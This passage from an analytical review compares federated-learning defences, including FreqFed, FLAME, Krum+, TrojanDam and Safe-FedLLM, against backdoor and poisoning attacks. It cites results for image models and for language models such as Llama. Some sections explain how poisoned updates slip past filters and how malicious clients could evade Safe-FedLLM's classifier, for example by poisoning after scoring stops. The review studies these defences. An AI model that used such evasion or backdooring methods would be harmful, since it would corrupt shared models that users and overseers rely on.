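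Neves describes that round as a near-complete replacement of the model. This is consistent with the server still dividing by ten clients, because three updates boosted threefold would then move the model 3 × 3/10, or 90%, of the way to the backdoored one. FreqFed's published algorithm instead divides by the number of accepted clients. With only three accepted, the model would move three times the distance to the backdoored one.

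Neurotoxin also got past FreqFed by chance in one round with rare inputs, and its backdoor still worked 88.1% of the time 600 rounds after the attack. One such event is weak evidence of how often FreqFed fails. But if the chance of failure were 1 in 300 per round, a server would have about a 4% chance of completing 1,000 rounds without one.

Projected training worked against FreqFed in most of the first 180 rounds. Sometimes the clustering algorithm left honest clients ungrouped or put them in smaller groups, so the server accepted only the attackers' updates. In Fereidooni and colleagues' own adaptive tests, the algorithm had grouped the honest clients together even when each had images of only one class.

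FreqFed repeatedly accepted some of MIGO's poisoned updates on common inputs. A perfect filter would have accepted 70 honest updates in every ten rounds, but FreqFed accepted far fewer. Rejecting honest updates helps the attacker because it leaves fewer of them to correct the poisoned ones and gives each accepted poisoned update more weight in the average.

Norm clipping probably failed against MIGO because small shifts, each limited to *fM*/*n* by the earlier formula, can add up over many rounds. In a separate test of ten defences, Neves halved the bound *M* to 0.2. Three attackers among ten clients could then move the model by up to 0.06 per round, or 18 over 300 rounds if they always pushed in the same direction, while MIGO searches for backdoored models within a distance of 3. The highest success rate on common inputs was 96.6% with the tighter bound, almost the same as before.

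Huang and Yang's claim looks better in the same test's comparison of FreqFed with FLAME. MIGO's highest success rates under FreqFed were 92.2% on common inputs, 99.0% on rare inputs and 96.5% on unseen inputs, compared with 88.6%, 99.0% and 90.8% under FLAME.

These were difficult conditions for any defence, because attackers made up 30% of the clients in every round of the attack. Neves also tested a single malicious client among 1,000, which the server picked about 15 times in 1,000 rounds. All three backdoors still reached success rates of 79–97%, but the server had no defence in that experiment. The result shows that rare poisoned updates can add up, but it doesn't show that they would get past FreqFed or a norm bound.

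In a word-prediction test with no defence and 1% malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate reached 100% but fell to zero within 100 rounds after the attack ended.

### Small leaks over hundreds of rounds

A filter can detect most poisoned updates and still let a backdoor develop. *TrojanDam*, a paper proposing a different kind of defence, tested FreqFed over hundreds of rounds on CIFAR-10. The server picked ten of its 100 clients each round. In the distributed attack, malicious clients made up 40% of the total, and each trained on one piece of the trigger. The attack began at round 430, when the model's accuracy was only about 78%.

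FreqFed initially detected over 90% of the poisoned updates, but the attack success rate still reached about 40% by round 600. With four attackers in each round, a 90% detection rate lets through an average of 0.4 poisoned updates per round, or 68 over 170 rounds. Later, the detection rate fell below 80% and the attack success rate rose above 90%.

This decline reinforces itself. Each malicious update that the filter accepts puts some of the backdoor into the global model, which every client then downloads. A malicious client then has less left to change, so its next update looks more like an honest one.

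The other long-run tests had surprising results when the number of attackers changed. Each rate in the table below is the average over the last 20 of 600 rounds of attack. "Clipping only" means the server adjusted the norm bound during training and used no other defence.

| Attack | Attackers in each round | Clipping only | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10% | 79.5% | 88.8% | 72.3% |
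| Neurotoxin | 20% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurotoxin | 30% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 15.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 40% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 12.9% |
| Distributed trigger | 40% | 96.8% | 99.1% | 92.0% |

FreqFed worked better against Neurotoxin when there were more attackers. A plausible reason is that several attackers with the same aim send similar models, which form their own group, while a lone attacker's model may be grouped with the honest ones. Most of Fereidooni and colleagues' tests used only large numbers of attackers, so they could make FreqFed look stronger than it is against a few.

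With 40% of clients malicious, FreqFed stopped Neurotoxin but not the distributed attack. The two attacks also used different triggers and training methods, so splitting the trigger may not be what defeated the filter. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoor attacks and found that none compared a split trigger with a complete one sent by the same number of attackers.

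They then made that comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when split and complete triggers had the same opportunity for tuning. The defences they tested, which included FLAME and norm clipping with noise but not FreqFed, filtered both about equally well. These results suggest that the number of attackers matters more than the split.

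Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on pieces of a trigger often responds to a single piece. The best piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% when the model was trained on the whole trigger. FreqFed's own test of the distributed attack found a success rate of 0.4%, but it used only the whole trigger, so it doesn't show whether any single piece still worked.

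In seven of the 26 combinations mentioned earlier, attacks succeeded more often with FreqFed than with adaptive clipping and no filter. The gap was largest for a backdoor that responded to its trigger only in images of one class. On ResNet34, this backdoor worked 93.8% of the time with FreqFed and 48.3% with clipping alone.

Filtering can increase an attacker's weight because FreqFed averages only the models it accepts. If it accepts one attacker and four honest clients out of ten, the attacker's weight in the average doubles from 10% to 20%. FreqFed also doesn't clip the updates it accepts, so their length has no limit.

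The results also varied by network. Against Neurotoxin with a backdoor that used cars in front of striped walls, the attack success rate under FreqFed was 77% on ResNet18, 0% on ResNet34 and 54% on VGG16. These differences would be odd if poisoning reliably altered low frequencies in every network, but they don't prove the low-frequency theory wrong. The attacks also differed in length, at 600, 400 and 300 rounds respectively, and one badly chosen group can determine the outcome of a whole run.

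### Poison spread across honest clients

FreqFed assumes that most clients send clean updates. Honest clients can unknowingly break this assumption if they train on poisoned data from public sources. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* studied this in two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Over 100 rounds, ten clients trained low-rank adapters to answer questions. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or meaningless letter pairs.

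With no defence, the attack success rate was 93–99.5% when 10% of all the training data was poisoned and spread among the clients, and above 70% when 2% was poisoned. No client altered its update or tried to evade a filter, so the only constraint on the updates was that they came from ordinary training.

The study treats the backdoor as a weak signal that many clients share. It approximates the update from a client with some poisoned data as

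$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{backdoor}} + \epsilon_k$$

Here λ is the influence of the poisoned data and ε<sub>k</sub> is variation specific to client k. If a share ρ of clients hold poisoned data, the average update contains ρλ times the backdoor part. Independent variation partly cancels in the average, shrinking to about a third of its size with ten clients, but the backdoor parts don't cancel because they all point the same way.

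The study measures the signal by dividing the average update's energy along the backdoor direction by the energy of the rest of the update. In the experiments, this ratio rose quickly, peaked and then fell. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples cause few errors, so clients with poisoned data send almost normal updates. The same effect could help explain why FreqFed detected fewer attackers later in the long-run test.

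A server couldn't use this ratio as a detector, because finding the backdoor direction means comparing the average update from clients that hold poisoned data with the average from clients that don't, and the server doesn't know which clients are which.

The study tested FreqFed, Krum and FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before combining all updates with a robust rule. When fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, FreqFed and Krum kept the attack success rate close to zero, but their main-task accuracy was 1–2% lower on average. With FoundationFL, the success rate rose as more clients were affected. All three defences failed once most clients held poisoned data.

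The abstract describes existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective against this threat", but the results support this for FreqFed and Krum only when most clients hold poisoned data. Both defences worked below that level, though they had little to stop when only one client in ten was affected. With a poison ratio of 10%, the undefended attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in that case, compared with more than 60% when four clients in ten were affected.

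The clients in the main experiments also had similar data, which makes an unusual group easier to identify. A filter might do worse if honest clients differed more, and it would lose more by rejecting clients whose data was mostly clean.

Krum's result also bears on the orthogonality objection. Krum measures distances between updates without using frequencies, yet it did about as well as FreqFed in this test, so the difference that separated the affected clients was already present in the raw updates. The study didn't test whether the low frequencies contained more of that difference than a random projection would.

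Whether fewer than half the clients are affected depends on where the poison comes from. If each organisation collects its own data, an attacker may reach only a few of them. If they all download the same public dataset, every client could hold some poison. Choosing the largest group wouldn't help in that case, because there would be no clean clients to choose.

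## Whether combined defences close the gaps

A server can check both the length and the spectrum of every update, so that an attacker has to pass two tests. This helps most when an update that passes one test tends to fail the other. A norm bound and FreqFed are too similar for that, because shortening an update to meet the norm bound also helps it pass FreqFed. FreqFed compares whole models, and a shorter update leaves the poisoned model closer to the honest ones. A norm bound would combine better with a defence that catches short poisoned updates or limits the harm they can do.

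### FLAME: angle, length and noise

FLAME, published in 2022, is an early combination that researchers have tested widely. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It clusters the clients by cosine distance, keeps the main group and drops the rest.
2. It finds the median norm, *S*, and clips every remaining update to it.
3. It averages the updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter.

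The noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy and more noise.

In principle, each step makes up for a weakness in another. Clustering by angle ignores length, so clipping limits boosted updates that point in an ordinary direction. The noise is meant to counter the remaining poisoned updates, which are mainly short and point in ordinary directions.

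A rough calculation shows that noise can't cancel a steady push in one direction. Suppose the model has ten million parameters and σ is 0.001*S*. The noise vector is then about 3.2*S* long, more than three times the length of a typical update, but its component along any one direction is only about 0.001*S*. One accepted attacker among ten clients can move the model by 0.1*S* per round. After 100 rounds in the same direction, the attacker has moved it by 10*S*, while the noise along that direction has added up to about 0.01*S*. The noise can therefore only disturb the rest of the model enough to break the backdoor, which also puts the main task at risk.

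Fenaux and colleagues identify a related weakness to large groups of attackers who all send short updates. They cite an evaluation in which nine malicious clients out of 20 defeated FLAME.

### Norm clipping and FLAME under common conditions

In most papers, researchers test a new defence against attacks and rival defences they chose themselves. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is useful because it ran the same attacks against every defence. The table shows averages over two training methods and over IID and non-IID data. In the runs where clients made several passes over their data, four of the 20 clients were malicious.

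| Defence | Attack success, targeted attacks: MNIST | Attack success, targeted attacks: CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, untargeted attacks: MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted attacks: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 54.5% | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 76.6% | 67.4% |

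Norm clipping did about as well as FLAME against untargeted attacks, but it barely helped against targeted ones. Several of the targeted attacks use ordinary training on poisoned data, which produces updates that clipping barely shortens. The result depends on the chosen clipping threshold, so a lower one might have worked better.

FLAME is the only defence in the table that did reasonably well in all four columns. It was less reliable when there were many attackers. As their share rose from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 20% with FLAME and by about 1% with FLTrust.

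Lian and colleagues tested a smaller group of attackers in their study of distributed backdoors, with four malicious clients out of 100. The server picked ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds. The attackers trained on poisoned data and did not boost their updates. When all four used the complete trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 71.5% under clipping with noise, 27.7% under FLAME, 20.6% under FLTrust and 9.4% under Multi-Krum. On MNIST, it was below 1% under all four defences. On CIFAR-10, FLAME protected better than clipping with noise but had lower main-task accuracy (81.5% compared with 86.6%).

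FLAME did much worse in *TrojanDam*, where one of the ten clients in every round was malicious and most attacks lasted 600 rounds. In 13 of 14 combinations of backdoor and training method on ResNet18, the attack success rate was higher under FLAME than under adaptive clipping alone. FLAME's filter may have done more harm than good by rejecting honest updates. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it also rejected honest updates and accepted attackers more often than honest clients.

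The number of poisoned updates probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the experiment by Lian and colleagues, the server would have received about 80 poisoned updates, and FLAME accepted about 22% of them (17 or 18). In the *TrojanDam* experiment, the server received 600.

FLAME's performance also depends on the attacker's learning rate. One backdoor in the *TrojanDam* tests blends a faint pattern into the image. Its success rate under FLAME fell from 88.8% to 12.3% when the attacker raised the learning rate, because the poisoned updates then stood out. An attacker who knows about the filter has no reason to train that way. With more uneven client data, FLAME sometimes missed the poisoned updates even at the higher learning rate, and the backdoor's success rate was 92.8%.

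Neither systematic study shows how frequency-based defences compare under these conditions. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 17 defences, none of them frequency-based, and Lian and colleagues list FreqFed but did not run it.

Some coordinated attacks reviewed by Lian and colleagues are designed to defeat any check on individual updates. The attackers shrink or rotate each update while preserving the sum, so that no single update looks suspicious but the average moves as far as before. A norm bound still prevents such a group from moving the average by more than *fM*/*n* per round. A filter that flags updates with unusual angles or frequencies does not guarantee any such limit.

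### Hammer and Anvil: catch large changes, then remove small ones

Fenaux and colleagues combine a defence that works during training with one that cleans the finished model. Let *g* be the distance between the average honest update and the average poisoned update in a round. Their argument has three steps:

1. The larger *g* is, the easier it is to reject or limit the poisoned updates. Above some value *g*<sub>1</sub>, the first defence stops the backdoor.
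2. The smaller *g* is, the closer the final model is to a clean one, and the easier it is to remove the backdoor by further training on clean data. Below some value *g*<sub>2</sub>, the second defence removes it.
3. The attacker can therefore succeed only when *g* lies between *g*<sub>2</sub> and *g*<sub>1</sub>.

The abstract concludes that the combination, "given the right set of parameters, must succeed against any attack". That would follow if there were no gap between the values of *g* that the two defences cover. But the paper doesn't prove that there is none, and it poses the size of the gap as a research question.

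The argument also treats *g* as a property of one round, but the cleaning happens once, after training, when small pushes may have added up. In the earlier example, 100 pushes of 0.1 in the same direction moved the model by 10. Small updates therefore don't guarantee that the finished backdoor will be easy to remove.

The best version, Krum+, uses Krum during training. The server then fine-tunes the model on its own clean data, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. This method came from centrally trained models, and on a federated model it destroyed accuracy without removing the backdoor. Clipping the gradients during fine-tuning fixed that. (This clipping limits the server's own training steps, not the clients' updates.)

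Fenaux and colleagues tested these combinations on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients whose data was similar. The attackers again saw every honest update. When the defence included a norm bound, they made their updates as large as the bound allowed. When it included Krum, they kept their updates close enough to the honest average for Krum to select them. Even with a single attacker, Krum selected the poisoned update in every round. The model became more accurate because the poisoned update contained part of the honest average, whereas Krum normally uses only one client's update.

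Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was above 90% in every case below. The table shows the rate after the server fine-tuned on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Fine-tuning only | Norm bound and fine-tuning | Krum and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 40.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 91.5% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 84.0% | 36.3% |
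| Main-task accuracy | 79–82% | 84% | 75–76% |

Krum and fine-tuning clearly work better together, since Krum alone did not keep the backdoor out and fine-tuning alone did not remove it. But Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack success rate is below 50%. With eight attackers, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of trigger inputs under Krum+. A blended trigger was less effective, with a success rate of at most 9.4%.

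Krum+ limited the older attacks tested, including model replacement and Neurotoxin, to a success rate of at most 15.4%. On non-IID data, it kept the adaptive attack's success rate below 50%.

They describe the loss of accuracy as small, at most 4.1 percentage points compared with Krum alone, but Krum had already made the model less accurate. Norm bounding without fine-tuning gave 86–88% accuracy, so a server that chose Krum+ instead would lose 10–13 points. With only 500 clean images, accuracy under Krum+ fell to 57–64%.

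The need for clean data is awkward because federated learning exists largely for cases where the server has none. On MNIST digits, training on the server's 2,400 clean images alone gave 94.7% accuracy, while Krum+ gave at least 97.4%. In the worst case, the clients' 57,600 images added only 2.7 points.

Too little clean data can also leave the backdoor in place. Fenaux and colleagues ran Krum+ five times with 100 images, and in one run the backdoor still worked 67.7% of the time. Lian and colleagues also used 100 images to repair models trained without a defence, and neither ordinary fine-tuning nor pruning removed the backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced the attack success rate to 12–58%, but accuracy fell by 5.6–9.6 points.

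The trigger's shape also mattered. When the attackers put its four pieces in the corners of the image, the backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time after Neural Cleanse if each attacker had trained on one piece, and 35.4% of the time if they had all trained on the complete trigger. A cleaning method that works on a small patch may therefore do worse on a trigger spread across the image.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacks also test the cleaning step, because they make the poisoned update as large as the first defence allows. Separately, they adapted Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. With eight attackers and no defence during training, fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 35.7%. A harder test would use a single attack designed both to get past Krum and to survive the cleaning step.

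The version with a norm bound is weaker, but it suits secure aggregation better. Clients can prove that their hidden updates respect a bound, and the server needs only the finished model to clean it. Krum has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. With one attacker in 20 clients, the norm-bound version reduced the attack success rate to 17.3% and kept accuracy eight points higher than Krum+ did. It failed once four clients were malicious.

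### TrojanDam: leaving less room for a backdoor

*TrojanDam* assumes that some poisoned updates will always get through. Honest training changes some of a network's parameters a lot and hardly changes others. Neurotoxin puts its backdoor in the second group because honest updates rarely overwrite it there. TrojanDam trains those parameters on something else, so that the attacker is no longer alone in changing them.

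Before sending out the model in each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes a set of unrelated images, adds fresh random noise to each and gives each a random label. The paper calls these flood data.
2. It takes a second set of unrelated images and labels them with the current model's own predictions. These stand in for the clients' data, which the server can't see.
3. It finds the convolution filters that respond strongly to the flood data but matter little for the stand-in data.
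4. It trains only those filters, about 15% of the parameters, on both sets, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

The clients then train as usual, and the server clips and averages their updates. Because the noise and labels change every round, the selected filters must keep learning new associations. A backdoor is also an association between an unusual pattern and a label, so it competes with these new associations.

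In TrojanDam's main test, the server used 800 flood images and 300 stand-in images from CIFAR-100 to protect a CIFAR-10 model. Against Neurotoxin with the blended trigger, TrojanDam reduced the attack success rate to 10.0%, compared with 72.3% under FreqFed. Across the 14 combinations with one attacker per round, the highest attack success rate under TrojanDam was 36.0%, which PFedBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, reached after only 100 rounds. When four of every ten clients each trained on a piece of the trigger, the rate was 29.6%.

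Clipping was essential in one test where the attacker trained so aggressively that its updates could dominate the average. The attack success rate was 69.3% with clipping alone, 52.5% with TrojanDam alone and 18.9% with both. This is good evidence for combining defences that work in different ways, since clipping limits the size of each update and TrojanDam's server-side training counters the malicious influence that remains.

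But the published algorithm clips updates to their *average* norm, which one very long update can raise. In the earlier example, where one client in ten raised the average from 1 to about 101, that client's clipped update would still be about 101 times as long as the others. The test with aggressive training used the median norm, which avoids this problem and is probably the better choice for anyone using TrojanDam.

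The defence also seems to delay a persistent attacker more than it stops one. The attack success rate reached 35% in round 588 with 200 flood images and in round 2,104 with 800. If the attack began in round 430, as in the main tests, it took about 160 rounds to reach that rate with 200 images and almost 1,700 with 800. Using 800 images instead of 200 reduced main-task accuracy from 89.0% to 86.7%. Accuracy was 90.2% when TrojanDam ran without an attacker.

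TrojanDam is easier to deploy than Krum+ because the server doesn't need data like the clients', but the unrelated images it uses do have to be varied. A blended backdoor planted with Chameleon succeeded 22.6% of the time when the flood images came from CIFAR-100, 65.0% when they were handwritten characters, and 55.7% when they were pure noise. All the experiments used images, and it isn't obvious what would count as unrelated data for a language model, which has already been trained on most kinds of text.

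*TrojanDam* also tested an attacker who tries to identify the filters the server trains and avoid them. The backdoor succeeded 19.7% of the time, and less often when the server trained more filters. The paper's explanation is that honest clients change the remaining filters most, so the attacker must again compete with their updates. An attacker who instead simulated the server's extra training and looked for a trigger that survives it might do better, especially as the optimised trigger in PFedBA already gave the defence its worst result.

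### Language models trained through adapters

Companies that tune a language model together usually exchange only the thin matrices *A* and *B* of low-rank adapters, which complicates measuring their updates. If a client multiplies *B* by ten and divides *A* by ten, the product *BA* stays the same, and so does the client's model. But if both matrices had norm 1, their combined norm rises from about 1.4 to 10, and their discrete cosine transform changes too. The designer of a defence therefore has to choose whether to measure the matrices or their product, and results for one may not apply to the other.

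Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe-FedLLM* that older defences do little in this setting. Their malicious clients tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on harmful conversations. The clients used no trigger and aimed to make the model answer dangerous requests in general. Their updates were constrained only by coming from ordinary training. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe, for two sources of honest conversations.

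| Malicious clients and defence | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain averaging | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| 30%, plain averaging | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| 30%, Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| 30%, FLAME | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| 30%, Safe-FedLLM | 66.0–77.1% | 51.4–54.8% |

Even with only 20% of clients malicious, the first figure fell to 20.8% under plain averaging. FLAME and Multi-Krum had done fairly well on images in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, so a good result on images is weak evidence that a defence will protect language models.

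In Safe-FedLLM, the server trains a simple classifier before federated training begins, using labelled examples of honest and malicious updates and looking only at the changes to *B* in the model's first layer. During federated training, the classifier estimates how likely each update is to be malicious, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight. If nearly all the clients in a round look suspicious, the server skips the round. Unlike an outlier filter, the classifier doesn't need an honest majority, because its standard for what counts as malicious is fixed in advance.

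The range in the table covers three versions of the defence, and a client that controls its own software could exploit each of them. The classifier becomes less reliable as the model changes, so two versions stop revising clients' scores after the early rounds. A client could behave well until then and start poisoning afterwards. The third version requires each client to train a separate adapter only for inspection. This avoids the classifier's loss of reliability and gave the best result on LMSYS-Chat, but a malicious client could train the inspected adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data.

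The classifier also has to recognise attacks that differ from its training examples. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack, AugMP, that imitates honest adapter updates. The attackers observe some honest clients' updates, learn how the entries vary together, and build updates that raise the model's error. They keep each update's distance from the global update, and its angle to other clients' updates, within the normal range.

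Two of the seven clients were malicious, and training lasted 50 rounds. On a news classification task, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for DistilBERT, 26 for Pythia and 6 for Qwen2.5. These models have between 67 million and 500 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The malicious updates overlapped with honest ones in both distance and angle. In an ablation that built malicious updates from the honest average instead, they were about 60% closer to the global update than honest ones were. A norm bound would not reject such updates, but a filter might detect them because they are unusually close to the global update.

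Cai and colleagues inferred from the overlap that AugMP would evade defences, but did not test it against any. A norm bound would probably accept the updates because they lie at ordinary distances from the global update. FreqFed's response is harder to predict because AugMP does not limit low-frequency and high-frequency differences separately. Two updates can be equally far from the average even if one differs mainly in the low frequencies and the other in the high ones. FreqFed would detect only the first.

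Access to honest updates may be the hardest condition for a real attacker to meet. Secure aggregation would hide these updates from other clients and the server, but FreqFed, FLAME and Safe-FedLLM all need the server to see individual updates.

Having clients send fewer parameters doesn't reliably protect a model either. Cai and colleagues tested adapters of different sizes under attack, using questions from Yahoo! Answers. DistilBERT's accuracy was 63.3% with the smallest adapters and 52.6% when clients trained the whole model, which suggests that small adapters limit the damage. But Qwen2.5 was more accurate with much larger adapters (60.2%) than with the smallest (53.9%).
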